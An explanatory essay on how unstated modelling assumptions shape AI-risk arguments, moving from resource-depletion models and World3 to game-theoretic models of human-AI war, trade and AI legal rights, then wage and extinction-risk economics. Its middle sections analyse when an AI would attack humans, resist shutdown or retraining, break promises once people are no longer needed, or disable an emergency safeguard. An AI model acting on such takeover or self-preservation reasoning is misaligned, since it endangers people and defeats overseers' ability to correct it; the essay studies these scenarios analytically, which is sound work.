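# How hidden modelling assumptions decide the conclusions of arguments about AI risk

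## What is a modelling frame, and how can it settle a conclusion in advance?

A modelling frame is the set of structural assumptions that determines what a model can represent, and therefore which conclusions it can support. People disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Neither side has past cases to count, so both reason from models. A few of these models consist of equations, but most exist only as a picture in someone's head of what AI is and how the world will respond to it.

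"Model" here just means "an ordered set of assumptions about a complex system", the definition used in *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972), a computer study of the world economy. The book gives the example of a farmer who decides what to plant by thinking about the land, the market and last year's weather.

Any such model rests on structural assumptions and parameters. A structural assumption specifies which quantities exist in the model, which of them can change and how they are connected. A parameter is a number set within that structure. In arguments about AI risk, the most common structural assumptions are about whether the total to be shared is fixed or can grow, whether AI is a tool or an agent, and whether people and AI systems stay as they are or adapt.

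### A stock that runs out, and one that does not

Suppose there are 100 units of a metal ore in the ground, and people start by using 1 unit a year. The ore would last 100 years at constant use, but about 55 if use grows 2% a year. Total use over T years is then (e^(0.02T) − 1) / 0.02, which reaches 100 when e^(0.02T) = 3, so T is ln 3 / 0.02, or 54.9 years.

Meadows and colleagues applied the same formula to nineteen minerals and fuels. Known reserves of chromium would have lasted 420 years if use had stayed constant. With use growing 2.6% a year, they would have lasted 95 years, and five times the reserves would have lasted only 154.

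We can add one process to the ore model while keeping the same stock, first-year use and growth in demand. Every year, people find ways to get the same service from 4% less ore. Demand for the service still grows 2% a year, so ore use shrinks by about 2% a year. Total use over all future time is then 1 / 0.02, or 50 units, so the ore never runs out and half of it stays in the ground.

| Change to the ore model | Years until the ore runs out |
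|---|---|
| None | 55 |
| Stock doubled to 200 units | 80 |
| Stock raised to 1,000 units | 152 |
| Growth of demand halved to 1% a year | 69 |
| Efficiency improves 4% a year | Never |

The stock and the growth rate of demand are parameters, and changing them can move the date a long way. But in a model without efficiency gains, no finite stock combined with a positive growth rate will produce the answer "never", so the model's structure rules out that answer before anyone measures the stock.

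Leaving efficiency out of the model is arithmetically the same as setting its rate of improvement at zero, but nobody chose that zero. A modeller who writes down a growth rate expects to defend it, whereas a process missing from the equations doesn't appear in the list of inputs, where a critic could question it. Once efficiency is in the model, the answer depends on how fast it improves. The ore lasts 69 years if efficiency improves 1% a year, 139 years at 2.5%, and for ever at 3% or more. Adding the process made "never" a possible answer to when the ore runs out, but we need evidence about the rate to know whether it is the right one.

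Changing a modelling frame changes the content of a model, whereas the framing effect in psychology comes from changing only the wording of a choice. The ore model with efficiency gains describes a different world from the ore model without them. In the disease problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, the options stayed the same. 72% of people preferred a programme certain to save 200 of 600 patients to a gamble with the same average result, but only 22% preferred it when the description was that 400 patients would die.

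### The world models of 1971 and 1972

The best-known case of a frame determining a forecast comes from environmental economics. Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded system dynamics, a method of simulating stocks and flows that affect one another through feedback. In June 1970 he addressed the Club of Rome, a group of industrialists, scientists and officials worried about the world's long-term future. Within weeks he had built a computer model of the whole world, which he published in 1971 in the book *World Dynamics*.

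The model follows population, natural resources, industrial capital, agricultural capital and pollution from 1900 to 2100. Each has an inflow and an outflow, except natural resources, which have only an outflow (Hecox 1976, *Limits to Growth Revisited*). In the default run, population rises and then declines as resources dwindle.

Forrester's colleague Dennis Meadows led the team that expanded this into World3, a model with about 150 equations. *The Limits to Growth* described the results for the general public. The standard run again ended in what the team called overshoot and collapse. Doubling the world's resources in the model did not prevent collapse, because the extra industry produced enough pollution to end growth anyway.

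Meadows and colleagues knew that readers would ask about technology, and they gave it a whole chapter. They wrote that there is "no single variable called 'technology' in the world model", on the ground that contraceptive pills and offshore oil rigs act on quite different parts of the system. So they entered each technology separately, mostly as a change that takes effect in 1975:

- With doubled resources, and recycling that cut the need for new raw materials per unit of output to a quarter, pollution stopped growth.
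- When they also cut pollution per unit of output to a quarter, food ran short.
- When they then doubled the yield of the land, industry grew so fast that it soon produced four times as much, which cancelled the pollution controls.
- With perfect birth control on top of all this, land, resources and pollution failed together, still before 2100.

These assumptions were generous for 1972, but in all of them the main improvements happen once and then stop, while growth continues. In the ore model, if ore use is cut to a quarter on the first day and then grows 2% a year, the ore runs out after 110 years instead of 55. An efficiency gain of 4% a year takes 35 years to match that cut, but it continues afterwards, and the ore never runs out. A one-off improvement, however large, only changes a parameter, as a bigger stock would.

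Forrester's own test had the same result. In the run published in Reason's *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems (Part II)*, technology halves the pollution from a given amount of industry. This delays collapse by 20 years, and population grows 25% larger before the collapse.

Critics soon noticed the gap. *The geo-politics of resilience* quotes the Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq, who complained that the MIT team had ruled out further technological progress despite the dramatic progress of the age. Robert Boyd, later known for work on cultural evolution, added technology to Forrester's equations in an August 1972 note in *Science*. He made it a separate variable that could grow over time and ease the pressure on food, resources and the environment, and the model no longer forecast collapse.

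The Cultural Evolution Society's *Model 8*, a teaching text that uses Forrester's original equations, explains that without technological progress the simulated humans behave rather like predators living off limited prey, and growth in the model cannot continue as it can when technology improves.

Boyd built the technological optimists' assumptions into the model, so the fact that it reached their conclusion is no evidence that they were right. But his result is good evidence that the original forecast depended on its assumptions about technology. Forrester's model left out sustained technological progress, so people could not use it to show that such progress would fail to prevent collapse.

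### The modellers' reply

The MIT team had published their answer five months before Boyd's note appeared. They argued that we cannot assume technology will arrive in time. Harm often appears late. Some carcinogens take up to 20 years to produce symptoms, and a population can keep growing for 70 years after fertility falls to below replacement level. Political and social institutions change even more slowly. The cost of a clean-up also rises steeply as more of the pollution is removed. At one sugar-processing plant, removing all the organic waste from the water would have cost 100 times as much as removing 30% of it. Meadows and colleagues called technological optimism "the most common and the most dangerous reaction" to their findings.

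The ore model gives this reply some support. If efficiency starts improving by 4% a year within about 20 years, the ore lasts for ever, but if the improvement starts in year 30, too much has already gone and the ore runs out in year 82. If the improvement starts at once but stops at a physical limit, when each unit of service needs a quarter as much ore as it did at first, use starts to grow again and the ore runs out after 104 years. Endless improvement is a structural assumption too, and an optimist who doesn't examine it makes the same kind of mistake as a pessimist who leaves improvement out.

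Boyd's change left the argument open but moved it to better questions: how soon technology responds to scarcity, how fast it improves, and whether the improvement lasts. People can look for evidence on all of these, which they could not do within a model that had no place for the answers.

The record since then mostly counts against leaving technology out. In most of Forrester's scenarios, living standards would by now have begun an irreversible decline. But Works in Progress' *Magical systems thinking* reports that world output is about five times its 1970 level after inflation, and that the death rate from air pollution fell from 185 per 100,000 people in 1990 to 100 in 2021.

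Defenders of the models object to judging them by whether their forecasts came true. Lane (2019), in *New Truths Begin as Heresies*, insists that neither Forrester nor the Meadows team was forecasting, and that they offered insight into how policies work. This is hard to reconcile with the first conclusion of *The Limits to Growth*, which puts the end of growth within a hundred years if present trends continue. American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012) makes the same complaint, but also mentions a comparison by Graham Turner that found a close match between the model and data for 1970 to 2000. The central prediction has not yet been fully tested, because resources in the standard run give out only around the middle of this century.

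### When a frame counts as hidden

Every model leaves things out, and most omissions are harmless. A frame counts as hidden when the argument does not state it, the conclusion depends on it, and a reasonable alternative exists.

An assumption can be stated openly in the original work and hidden in nearly every later argument that relies on it. *The Limits to Growth* states on page 130 that its model has no technology variable. This is much less visible in the book's headline conclusion, which supposes that "present growth trends" continue in population, industrialisation, pollution, food production and resource depletion. The list omits steady improvement in technique, which was also a trend at the time. Someone who read the conclusion in a newspaper had no way of knowing that the variable was missing. Even specialists had trouble checking the details, since by Hecox's account the full technical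 documentation took more than two and a half years to reach the public.

Whether a conclusion depends on a particular assumption needs testing, because it is easy to guess wrong. Critics of *Urban Dynamics*, Forrester's earlier model of a city, objected that it left out suburbs, which many people thought caused urban decay. According to Richardson's *What Jay Didn't Tell Us*, the MIT group added suburbs and ran the model again. The conclusions held, so they did not depend on leaving out the suburbs, even though this was a real omission in the model's structure.

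Other choices are details of the equations that few people would think to test. In World3, health services, nutrition, pollution and crowding all affect life expectancy, and the programmers had to decide whether to add these influences or multiply them. As American Scientist explains, if health services fell to zero, adding would remove only their contribution, while multiplying would reduce life expectancy to zero. The team multiplied, then limited the result to between 20 and 80 years. Only running the model again with addition would show whether this choice changes anything important.

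A rival assumption is reasonable if an informed person could defend it on the available evidence. Requiring rival assumptions to be reasonable rules out trivial objections. For example, a forecast of coal supplies depends on the assumption, usually unstated, that coal does not replenish on a human timescale. No geologist would dispute this, so leaving it unstated hides nothing worth arguing about.

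An assumption can meet all three conditions and still be correct. For example, an engineer might predict that the ore will run out in 55 years without mentioning efficiency gains, because she has watched them dwindle in her industry and thinks they are over. A colleague expects a new alloy to restart them. His view is reasonable, and her conclusion depends on rejecting it, but she doesn't say so. If the alloy fails, her assumption was correct. Pointing out the assumption obliges her to give reasons for it, but doesn't refute her.

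## Do humans and AIs divide a fixed total, or can both gain?

One common argument for expecting an AI takeover treats the world's resources as a fixed total. An advanced AI will probably have goals that differ at least slightly from human ones. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy, materials and computing power, and the AI cannot use what people are already using. So an AI that could take people's share has a reason to do so, and people who see this coming have a reason to shut the AI down first.

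Suppose the world produces 100 units of output a year, which people and an AI split evenly. If the AI attacks, it wins with probability 0.9, and the fighting permanently destroys 20% of output. The AI gets 80 units a year if it wins and nothing if it loses, so attacking yields an average of 0.9 × 80 = 72 units a year. Peace yields 50, so with these numbers the AI attacks.

This is a fixed-total model. The amount to be shared cannot grow, so one party's gain must be another's loss. Such a model doesn't always predict war. If the AI's chance of winning were 0.6, attacking would yield only 48, and the AI would do better to keep the peace. But the model leaves out anything people might do for the AI, so only the losses and risk of fighting can deter it.

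### What trade adds

Trade can make both sides better off even when the quantity of goods is fixed. Suppose there are 50 units of land and 50 units of computing power, and each side starts with half of each. A unit of land is worth 3 to people and 1 to the AI, while a unit of computing power is worth 1 to people and 3 to the AI. Each side's holdings are therefore worth 100 to it. If people trade all their computing power for all the AI's land, each side's holdings become worth 150 to it. Owning everything would be worth 200 to the AI, so an attack with the same odds and damage as before has an expected value of 0.72 × 200, or 144. That is more than the 100 the AI started with, but less than the 150 it can get by trading. The difference is small, though, and an AI that was certain to win would expect 160 and attack.

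People and AIs could also gain from each other in other ways:

- They could share the cost of research that both find useful, or of defences against dangers that threaten both.
- They might value some of the same things, in which case either side's spending on them would benefit the other.
- If one side wants resources soon and the other is happy to wait, they can trade present resources for future ones.
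- Each can specialise in the work that it gives up least to do.
- If they disagree about how likely something is, they can bet on it, and both will expect to gain.

All of these gains make peace more valuable, but the ones that conquest would destroy protect people best. A victorious AI would keep the land and the research results but lose the work of the people it had killed.

Sceptics often reply that humans don't trade with ants. Ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or keeping other insects off crops, and a million of them eat roughly 2 kg of food a day, which would cost about $3 in sugar. The main reason we don't hire them is that nobody can explain the job to them or agree a price. People and AIs can talk to each other, so this obstacle would not apply. But even if ants could talk, nobody would hire them once a machine could do the same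 job for less than the cost of their food, and people could face the same problem with AIs.

### A game between humans and AIs

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, turn the case for trade into a formal game. Humanity and AIs are the two players, and each can attack or ignore the other. For people, attacking means shutting an AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. For an AI, it means anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their own goals. In each cell, the payoff to humans comes first:

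| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

People do better by attacking, whether or not the AIs attack. They get 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the AIs ignore them, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the AIs attack. The same is true for the AIs. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other. Mutual attack is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither side can gain by switching alone. Economists call a game like this a prisoner's dilemma.

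Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, argue that current law pushes both sides towards this outcome. An AI is the property of the company that made it, so the company may delete or retrain it, backed by the police and courts. The company benefits from replacing a disobedient system, while everyone shares the risk that the system will fight back. The model covers only moderately powerful AIs, because people can switch off a weak AI and an overwhelmingly strong one would have little to fear from a war.

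Some obvious legal remedies fail in this game. Threatening an AI with punishment achieves little if it already expects deletion. A right not to be switched off transfers value from people to the AI without creating any, so people would be tempted to withdraw the right later. A treaty not to attack each other would fail because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies already can. Without an enforceable contract, a buyer does best by taking the goods without paying, and a seller by taking the money without delivering. Both expect this, so no sale happens and each gets a payoff of 1 instead of the 3 they would get from trading. If courts make a cheat pay damages, cheating brings only 2, so both sides keep their word. Property rights let the AI keep what it earns, and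 the right to sue stops people from getting better terms by threatening to damage the AI. An AI could then supply a vaccine in return for computing time, and keep making such deals indefinitely.

An attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker but ends the game, while a deal is worth 3 to each side and can be repeated. After 1,667 deals each side has 5,001, which is more than it would have gained by attacking.

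This calculation leaves out discounting, which means counting a payoff for less the later it arrives. Salib and Goldstein suggest in a footnote that discounting would generally just raise the number of deals required, but that is true only if the discounting is slight. At a discount rate of r per deal, an endless series of payoffs of 3 is worth 3 / r, which is more than 5,000 only if r is below 0.06%. At 5% a year, the two sides would have to make at least 82 deals a year, about one every four and a half days, for trade to be worth more than attack. If they made fewer, trade would always be worth less, however long it lasted. The payoffs are only illustrative, so this doesn't refute the argument, but it does mean that the result depends on how large and frequent the gains from trade are compared with the prize for conquest.

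Legal rights also leave mutual attack as a stable equilibrium alongside mutual trade, because a side that is about to be attacked gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. The more trade is worth, the less trust it requires. If all future trade is worth 5,001 to an AI, it should attack whenever it thinks there is more than about a 0.1% chance that people will. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold rises to 83%. Salib and Goldstein recommend granting the rights early, while AIs are still weak, because people would then be choosing to trade when they could have taken what they wanted.

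Human history offers some support for the idea that trade prevents violence. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past. In an experiment they cite, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. But an AI might be able to manufacture replacements for the people it trades with, which none of these groups could have done.

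### Does growth need people?

One structural assumption in the trading game favours peace. An attack brings a single payoff of 5,000 and then the game ends, so the victorious AI never builds or invents anything again.

We can test this assumption in the economy with 100 units of output by structural sensitivity analysis, which means changing one structural assumption while holding the rest fixed. At a discount rate of 5% a year, an income of x a year for ever is worth x / 0.05 today, or x / (0.05 − g) if it grows at a rate g. The AI still chooses between 50 a year under peace and an average of 72 a year from attacking, but now either income may grow.

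| Growth under peace | Growth after an attack | Value of peace to the AI | Value of attack to the AI | Better for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1,000 | 1,440 | Attack |
| 3% | 0% | 2,500 | 1,440 | Peace |
| 3% | 2% | 2,500 | 2,400 | Peace |
| 3% | 3% | 2,500 | 3,600 | Attack |

The first two rows show the usual dispute between a fixed-total model and a growth model, in which the amount to be shared can increase. The AI chooses peace in that growth model but attacks in the last row, which is also a growth model. The outcome depends on whether growth needs people. If peace brings 3% growth a year, the AI prefers it only if its economy would grow less than about 2.1% a year without people. People therefore have to add nearly a percentage point to annual growth for the AI to prefer peace.

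The AI also has to be patient. If its discount rate were above about 9.8%, it would attack even in the second row, where an attack ends growth.

The economy has room to grow. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economists' models, note that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. But room to grow doesn't settle whether people will be needed to do the work. Salib and Goldstein think people still have an advantage in most jobs that involve handling physical objects, but they don't expect this to last very long. Trammell and Korinek argue that if machines that can do all work can be built, however expensive they are, rising wages will eventually make them worth building.

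An AI might be able to replace people without losing what is distinctive about them. *Against Coercion* (2026), which also argues for AI property rights, mentions a scenario from the safety literature in which an AI replaces human civilisation with a digital copy and so keeps anything it might need from people.

Making war more destructive for the AI can protect people whether or not growth needs them. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt AIs far more than people. If an attack destroyed 45% of output instead of 20%, it would yield the AI 49.5 a year on average, less than the 50 it would get without attacking. That remains true even if the AI's economy could grow just as fast without people. The threat would have to be believable, and the system would have to survive an AI's attempts to disable it.

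### Why the two sides might fight anyway

War destroys things, so there is usually some deal that both sides would prefer to fighting. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard model of this from international relations. In the example without growth, the AI expects 72 a year from war and people expect 8 (0.1 × 80). Peace leaves the full 100 to divide, so both sides prefer any deal that gives the AI between 72 and 92 to war.

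In general, if the AI wins with probability p and war destroys a fraction d of the total, its share must lie between p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). (The paper misprints the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), which is the smallest share that people would accept.)

The takeover argument also assumes that the AI cannot ask for more than half of the total, which is why it attacks. If it can bargain, peace is possible even when the total is fixed, though people might end up with as little as 8% of output.

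#### Disagreement about who would win

Bargaining fails if both sides are too optimistic. Suppose output grows 1% a year under peace and not at all after a war. All future output under peace is then worth 100 / 0.04, or 2,500. If both sides agree that the AI has a 90% chance of winning, war is worth 1,440 to the AI and 160 to people, which leaves 900 to bargain over. But if each side thinks it has a 90% chance of winning, each insists on at least 1,440. Together they want at least 2,880, which is more than the 2,500 available.

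Faster growth can solve this problem. At 3% the total is worth 5,000, and even two sides that were both certain of victory would demand only 1,600 each. But this works only if both sides agree that war would end the growth. An AI that expects to manage 3% growth by itself values an attack at 3,600. People who believe the AI needs them would value that attack at 1,440, and would think an even split worth 2,500 was a generous offer. The two sides then go to war because they disagree about the structure of the economy, even if they agree about the military odds.

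Goldstein expects humans and AIs to disagree often about who would win a war between them. Scores on AI tests can't be translated into odds of winning, and there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. People who have always thought of AI as a docile tool may overestimate their chances. Either side may also bluff.

#### Shifting power

Even if both sides know the odds of winning a war, those odds may soon change. Suppose people would win a war today with probability 0.6, but in five years the AI's chance of winning will have risen to 0.9. Output grows 3% a year under peace and stops growing if there is a war. For people, attacking now is worth 0.6 × 80 / 0.05, or 960. A lasting even split would be worth 2,500, so they would much prefer it.

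But the split won't last. In five years the AI can demand new terms, and people will have to accept anything slightly better than fighting a war they would probably lose. Those terms are worth about 145 to them in today's value, and their half of output over the first five years brings that to about 375. Even if the AI let them have all the output until then, they would get only about 604. Attacking now is worth more to them, so they attack, although peace would have increased the total available to both sides.

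Goldstein thinks shifts like this are especially likely with AI, because more data and computing power make it steadily more capable, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems may help improve themselves. Sudden shifts are more dangerous than gradual ones because they leave less time to adjust the terms of a deal. One of his historical examples is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to prevent a shift in power.

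#### Promises that nobody can enforce

Peace can also break down because one side stops needing the other. Suppose economic growth depends on people for the next twenty years and then no longer does. After that, attacking will bring the AI 72 for every 50 it would get from peace, however large the economy has become. The AI may sincerely promise peace today, but nobody can hold it to that promise later. People who foresee this have a reason to attack in year nineteen, and an AI that foresees their attack has a reason to attack even earlier. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their peaceful outcome requires a game with no fixed end.

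*Against Coercion* raises the same objection, that a superintelligent AI might stay in a contract with people only while that was its safest option. The paper also argues that AIs would value such a contract as protection against one another. That gives them a reason to keep some system of law, but not necessarily one that includes people.

Some promises are hard to make because keeping them changes the balance of power. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker and can expect worse terms in every later negotiation. People who allow an AI to improve itself face the same problem, because the AI becomes stronger relative to them. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, since even a limited right to self-improvement would shift some power to the AI.

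He also worries about how far a war would go. Countries at war often respect limits, such as a coastline or a ban on nuclear weapons, because both sides recognise them without negotiating. AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory, so they would share fewer of these limits with us.

### What happens to wages

In the arguments so far, people have needed to be useful to AIs to be safe. They may also need to be useful to earn a living, and arguments about jobs can make a similar mistake about fixed totals. Machines doing more of the work need not leave less for people, because new technology also creates new kinds of work, such as web development. Economists call the assumption that the amount of work is fixed the lump-of-labour fallacy. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. If the newcomers have the same mix of skills as existing workers, wages return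 to their original level once investment catches up with the larger workforce.

But wages could still fall even if the amount of work isn't fixed. Human abilities are finite, and once machines can match all of them, machines can do the new jobs as well. There may then be unlimited work for people, but at wages too low to live on.

#### Comparative advantage and its limits

People can still gain from trade with an AI that is better at everything. Suppose there are two goods, designs and repairs, and this is what each side can make in an hour:

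| | Designs | Repairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 20 | 4 |
| Person | 1 | 2 |

The AI is better at both design and repair. But it gives up 5 designs for each repair, because it could make 20 designs in the time it takes to do 4 repairs. The person gives up only half a design for each repair. Because the person gives up less, they have what is called a comparative advantage in repairs, and this makes them worth hiring.

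The AI and the person each work for ten hours. Working separately, the AI makes 8 repairs in two hours and 160 designs in the other eight, while the person makes 12 repairs and 4 designs. If the person does only repairs and the AI only designs, together they still make 20 repairs, but 200 designs instead of 164. The person can then sell the AI 8 repairs for 16 designs. Both end up with as many repairs as before, but the AI has 184 designs instead of 160 and the person has 16 instead of 4.

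In an example from Salib and Goldstein, the same reasoning leads a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour to pay an accountant $300 for a tax return she could do herself in half an hour. But the lawyer is limited by her time, whereas an AI can run more copies of itself until it runs short of computing power or energy.

This puts a ceiling on wages. In the example, an hour of human repairs saves half an hour of AI time. If AI time costs $1 an hour, the AI can do the same repairs for $0.50, so the human wage cannot stay above $0.50 an hour without customers switching to the AI. Comparative advantage means both sides can gain from trade at some wage, but that wage may be too low to live on.

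Something like this happened to horses. The economic historian Gregory Clark writes that Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. There was always some wage at which they could have kept their jobs, but that wage no longer paid for their feed.

People may do better than horses in some kinds of work. Trammell and Korinek point out that spending on horses never fell to zero, and customers may go on wanting human childminders, athletes and priests. Salib and Goldstein add that much depends on which resource limits the AI. If it is short of energy, every person it employs uses up some of what it needs most, but if it is short of chips, it can pay people in food and electricity and still keep nearly all of what it needs most.

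#### Work that growth depends on

A wage of $0.50 an hour could buy much more than it does today. If AI can do any hour of human work for $0.50, the things people used to make also become cheap. A loaf of bread that takes six minutes of work would cost five cents, so an hour's wage would still buy ten loaves.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do every kind of work at some finite cost in computing power, and the supply of computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must increase for output to keep growing unless the value of that work rises without limit, from supplementary work, which need not increase. His examples of bottleneck work include producing energy and advancing science, while supplementary work includes hospitality, the arts and perhaps academic economics.

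In the long run the economy automates all the bottleneck work, even work that comparative advantage first gave to people, like the repairs in the example. As computing power grew, the AI would make more and more designs, while the number of people would still limit the number of repairs. If repairs are a bottleneck, they would hold back the whole economy, so it would be worth using some computing power on repairs too. From then on, a repair is worth only the computing power it saves. People may keep doing supplementary work, but it pays less than it would cost to automate, since otherwise someone would automate it.

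Since output grows with computing power and wages do not, workers' share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo's highest estimate is that a human brain performs 10^18 operations a second, so eight billion brains perform about 10^28. He cites an estimate that computers could eventually perform 10^54.

Restrepo proves that total wages in his model never fall below their level before AI. If they fell, some workers could set up a zone without AI and produce and earn what they did before. This holds for workers as a group, so people whose skills were once scarce can still lose a great deal. The proof also requires that labour and computing power are the only scarce inputs. If the zone needs land or energy as well, its members have to outbid the AI economy for them.

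#### Land

Someone who works eight hours at $0.50 an hour earns $4 a day. If a data centre would pay $5 to rent the land that grows their food for the day, they can't afford to eat, however cheap the farm labour is.

Trammell and Korinek study what happens when land, or some other natural resource, is in fixed supply. Natural resources now receive less than 5% of income, and even at 5%, land would hardly slow growth. Technological progress of 1% a year would produce growth of about 1.5% in an economy like today's and 20% in a fully automated one. The fixed supply affects wages much more. If machines are perfect replacements for workers and all progress goes into improving the machines, wages fall. If machines are imperfect replacements, wages rise as long as the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily machines can replace workers, is below 20. If land received 20% of income, that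 threshold would be only 5.

Wages can also fall without a shortage of land. Workers are productive partly because they have good equipment, and investors may buy robots instead. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, if a third of the income in the part of the economy that employs people goes to the owners of equipment, wages rise only when workers' productivity grows more than half as fast as the efficiency of robots.

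Most people could still become richer if they owned some of the land or computing power. Restrepo points out that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would rise even if the supply of land stayed fixed, and suggests sharing out the income from computing power as well. But that income would have to belong to people, and *Against Coercion* proposes giving AIs legal ownership of the computing power they run on, so that they have a stake in peace. Much of the income would then go to the AIs.

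## How much risk of extinction is faster growth worth?

Even if people get a good share of the gains from AI, they may have to risk extinction to get them. Economists and philosophers have tried to work out how much risk would be worth taking, and their answers range from about 0.001% to anything short of certain extinction. Much of the spread comes from how they model the value of extra consumption and whether they count people who haven't been born yet.

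The calculations share a rule for when to go ahead with AI. Let V₀ be the value of the future without AI, and V₁ its value if AI arrives and goes well, with extinction valued at zero. If AI causes extinction with probability δ, the expected value of going ahead is (1 − δ) × V₁, and people should go ahead if this is at least V₀. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − V₀ / V₁, which is 50% if success would double the value of the future and about 4.8% if it would add only 5%.

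### How much better is it to be richer?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% for each year people use it, but also brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. He made up the 1% as an illustration. He asks when people should switch the AI off.

Another year of AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of extinction. That trade is worth making as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about six years of consumption, since estimates value it at around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000 a year. But this ratio rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying.

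The utility function describes how well-being rises with consumption, and a number called the coefficient of relative risk aversion sets how sharply the function curves. If the coefficient is 1, utility is logarithmic and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

With logarithmic utility, a year of life becomes worth ten years of consumption only once consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. With a coefficient of 2, consumption has to grow by 57%, so people should stop after four and a half years, having taken a 4% risk. With a coefficient of 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, having taken a 2% risk.

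Doubling the annual risk from 1% to 2% would halve the limit, from ten years of consumption to five. The average American already values a year of life at more than that, so they shouldn't use the AI at all. But with a coefficient of 2, someone who consumes half as much values a year of life at only two and a half years of their own consumption, so they would be better off taking the risk.

### Why infinite growth doesn't help much

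In a second model, Jones replaces the annual risk with a single risk at the start. If humanity survives, consumption grows 10% a year instead of 2%. Each future year counts for 2% less than the one before, partly because people die at a rate of 1% a year.

With a coefficient of 2, the utility of a year is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. A year at today's consumption is worth 6, and no level of consumption can raise that above 7. The total over all future years is 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02), or 325, without AI, and 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10), or 341.7, with it. The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. With logarithmic utility, the totals are 350 and 550, and the cutoff is 36%.

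Suppose AI made consumption infinite on the first day. With a coefficient of 2, every year would then be worth 7, and the total would be 350. The cutoff rises only to 7.1%, because a year of life today is already worth six-sevenths of that maximum. Economists call utility "bounded" when it has a maximum like this. If the coefficient is 1 or less, utility is unbounded, so infinite consumption is infinitely valuable and any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking.

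Jones gives these cutoffs, using 1.01 to stand in for logarithmic utility:

| Coefficient of risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

For 10% growth, raising the coefficient lowers the cutoff gradually, as one would expect of an ordinary parameter. But the coefficient also determines whether utility has a ceiling, which is a structural assumption. Without a ceiling, a large enough gain can justify almost any risk.

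Longer lives avoid the ceiling because they add years instead of making each year better. If AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5%, each future year counts for 1.5% less than the year before, instead of 2% less. The most the future could be worth then rises from 7/0.02, or 350, to 7/0.015, or 467. So for anyone with a coefficient of 2 or 3, whether AI would extend life matters far more than whether it would make people rich or infinitely rich.

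Jones prefers a risk-aversion coefficient above 1, partly because he finds it unappealing to accept every risk, however large, short of certain extinction. Most estimates for individuals are also above 1. But they come from ordinary economic choices, and it is far from obvious that humanity should use the same number when deciding how much extinction risk to accept.

### Safety spending with and without a ceiling

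Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, found the same sensitivity to curvature. They compared growth of 1.75% a year without an AI takeover to much faster growth with one. If the AI economy grows 30% a year and the discount rate is 3%, the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 45% with logarithmic utility, 0.28% with a coefficient of 1.5 and about 0.001% with a coefficient of 2. (The text of the paper misprints the middle figure as 0.0028%.) Certain extinction would be acceptable if it came at least 42 years after the takeover with logarithmic utility, or at least 196 years after it with a coefficient of 1.5.

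Growiec and Prettner's cutoffs with bounded utility are thousands of times lower than Jones's in some cases. The difference comes from how much a year of life is worth at the start, not from curvature. Jones fits his utility function to the American estimate that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With a coefficient of 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, or nearly $2 billion for an average American. Using Jones's figure of six in their calculation, with everything else unchanged, raises the cutoff from 0.001% to 7.8%.

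But Growiec and Prettner's main conclusion is that the world spends far too little on AI safety, and they reach it with both bounded and unbounded utility. We can check this with Jones's numbers. Suppose AI will bring 10% growth and carries a 1% risk of extinction, which is low enough to justify going ahead with either kind of utility. With bounded utility (a coefficient of 2), people should be willing to give up as much as 29% of their consumption for ever to remove that risk. With logarithmic utility, which is unbounded, they should give up as much as 10%, because the future they might lose is so valuable. The world spends far less than either amount. These figures only measure what removing the risk would be worth, so to justify spending more we also need evidence that it would reduce the risk.

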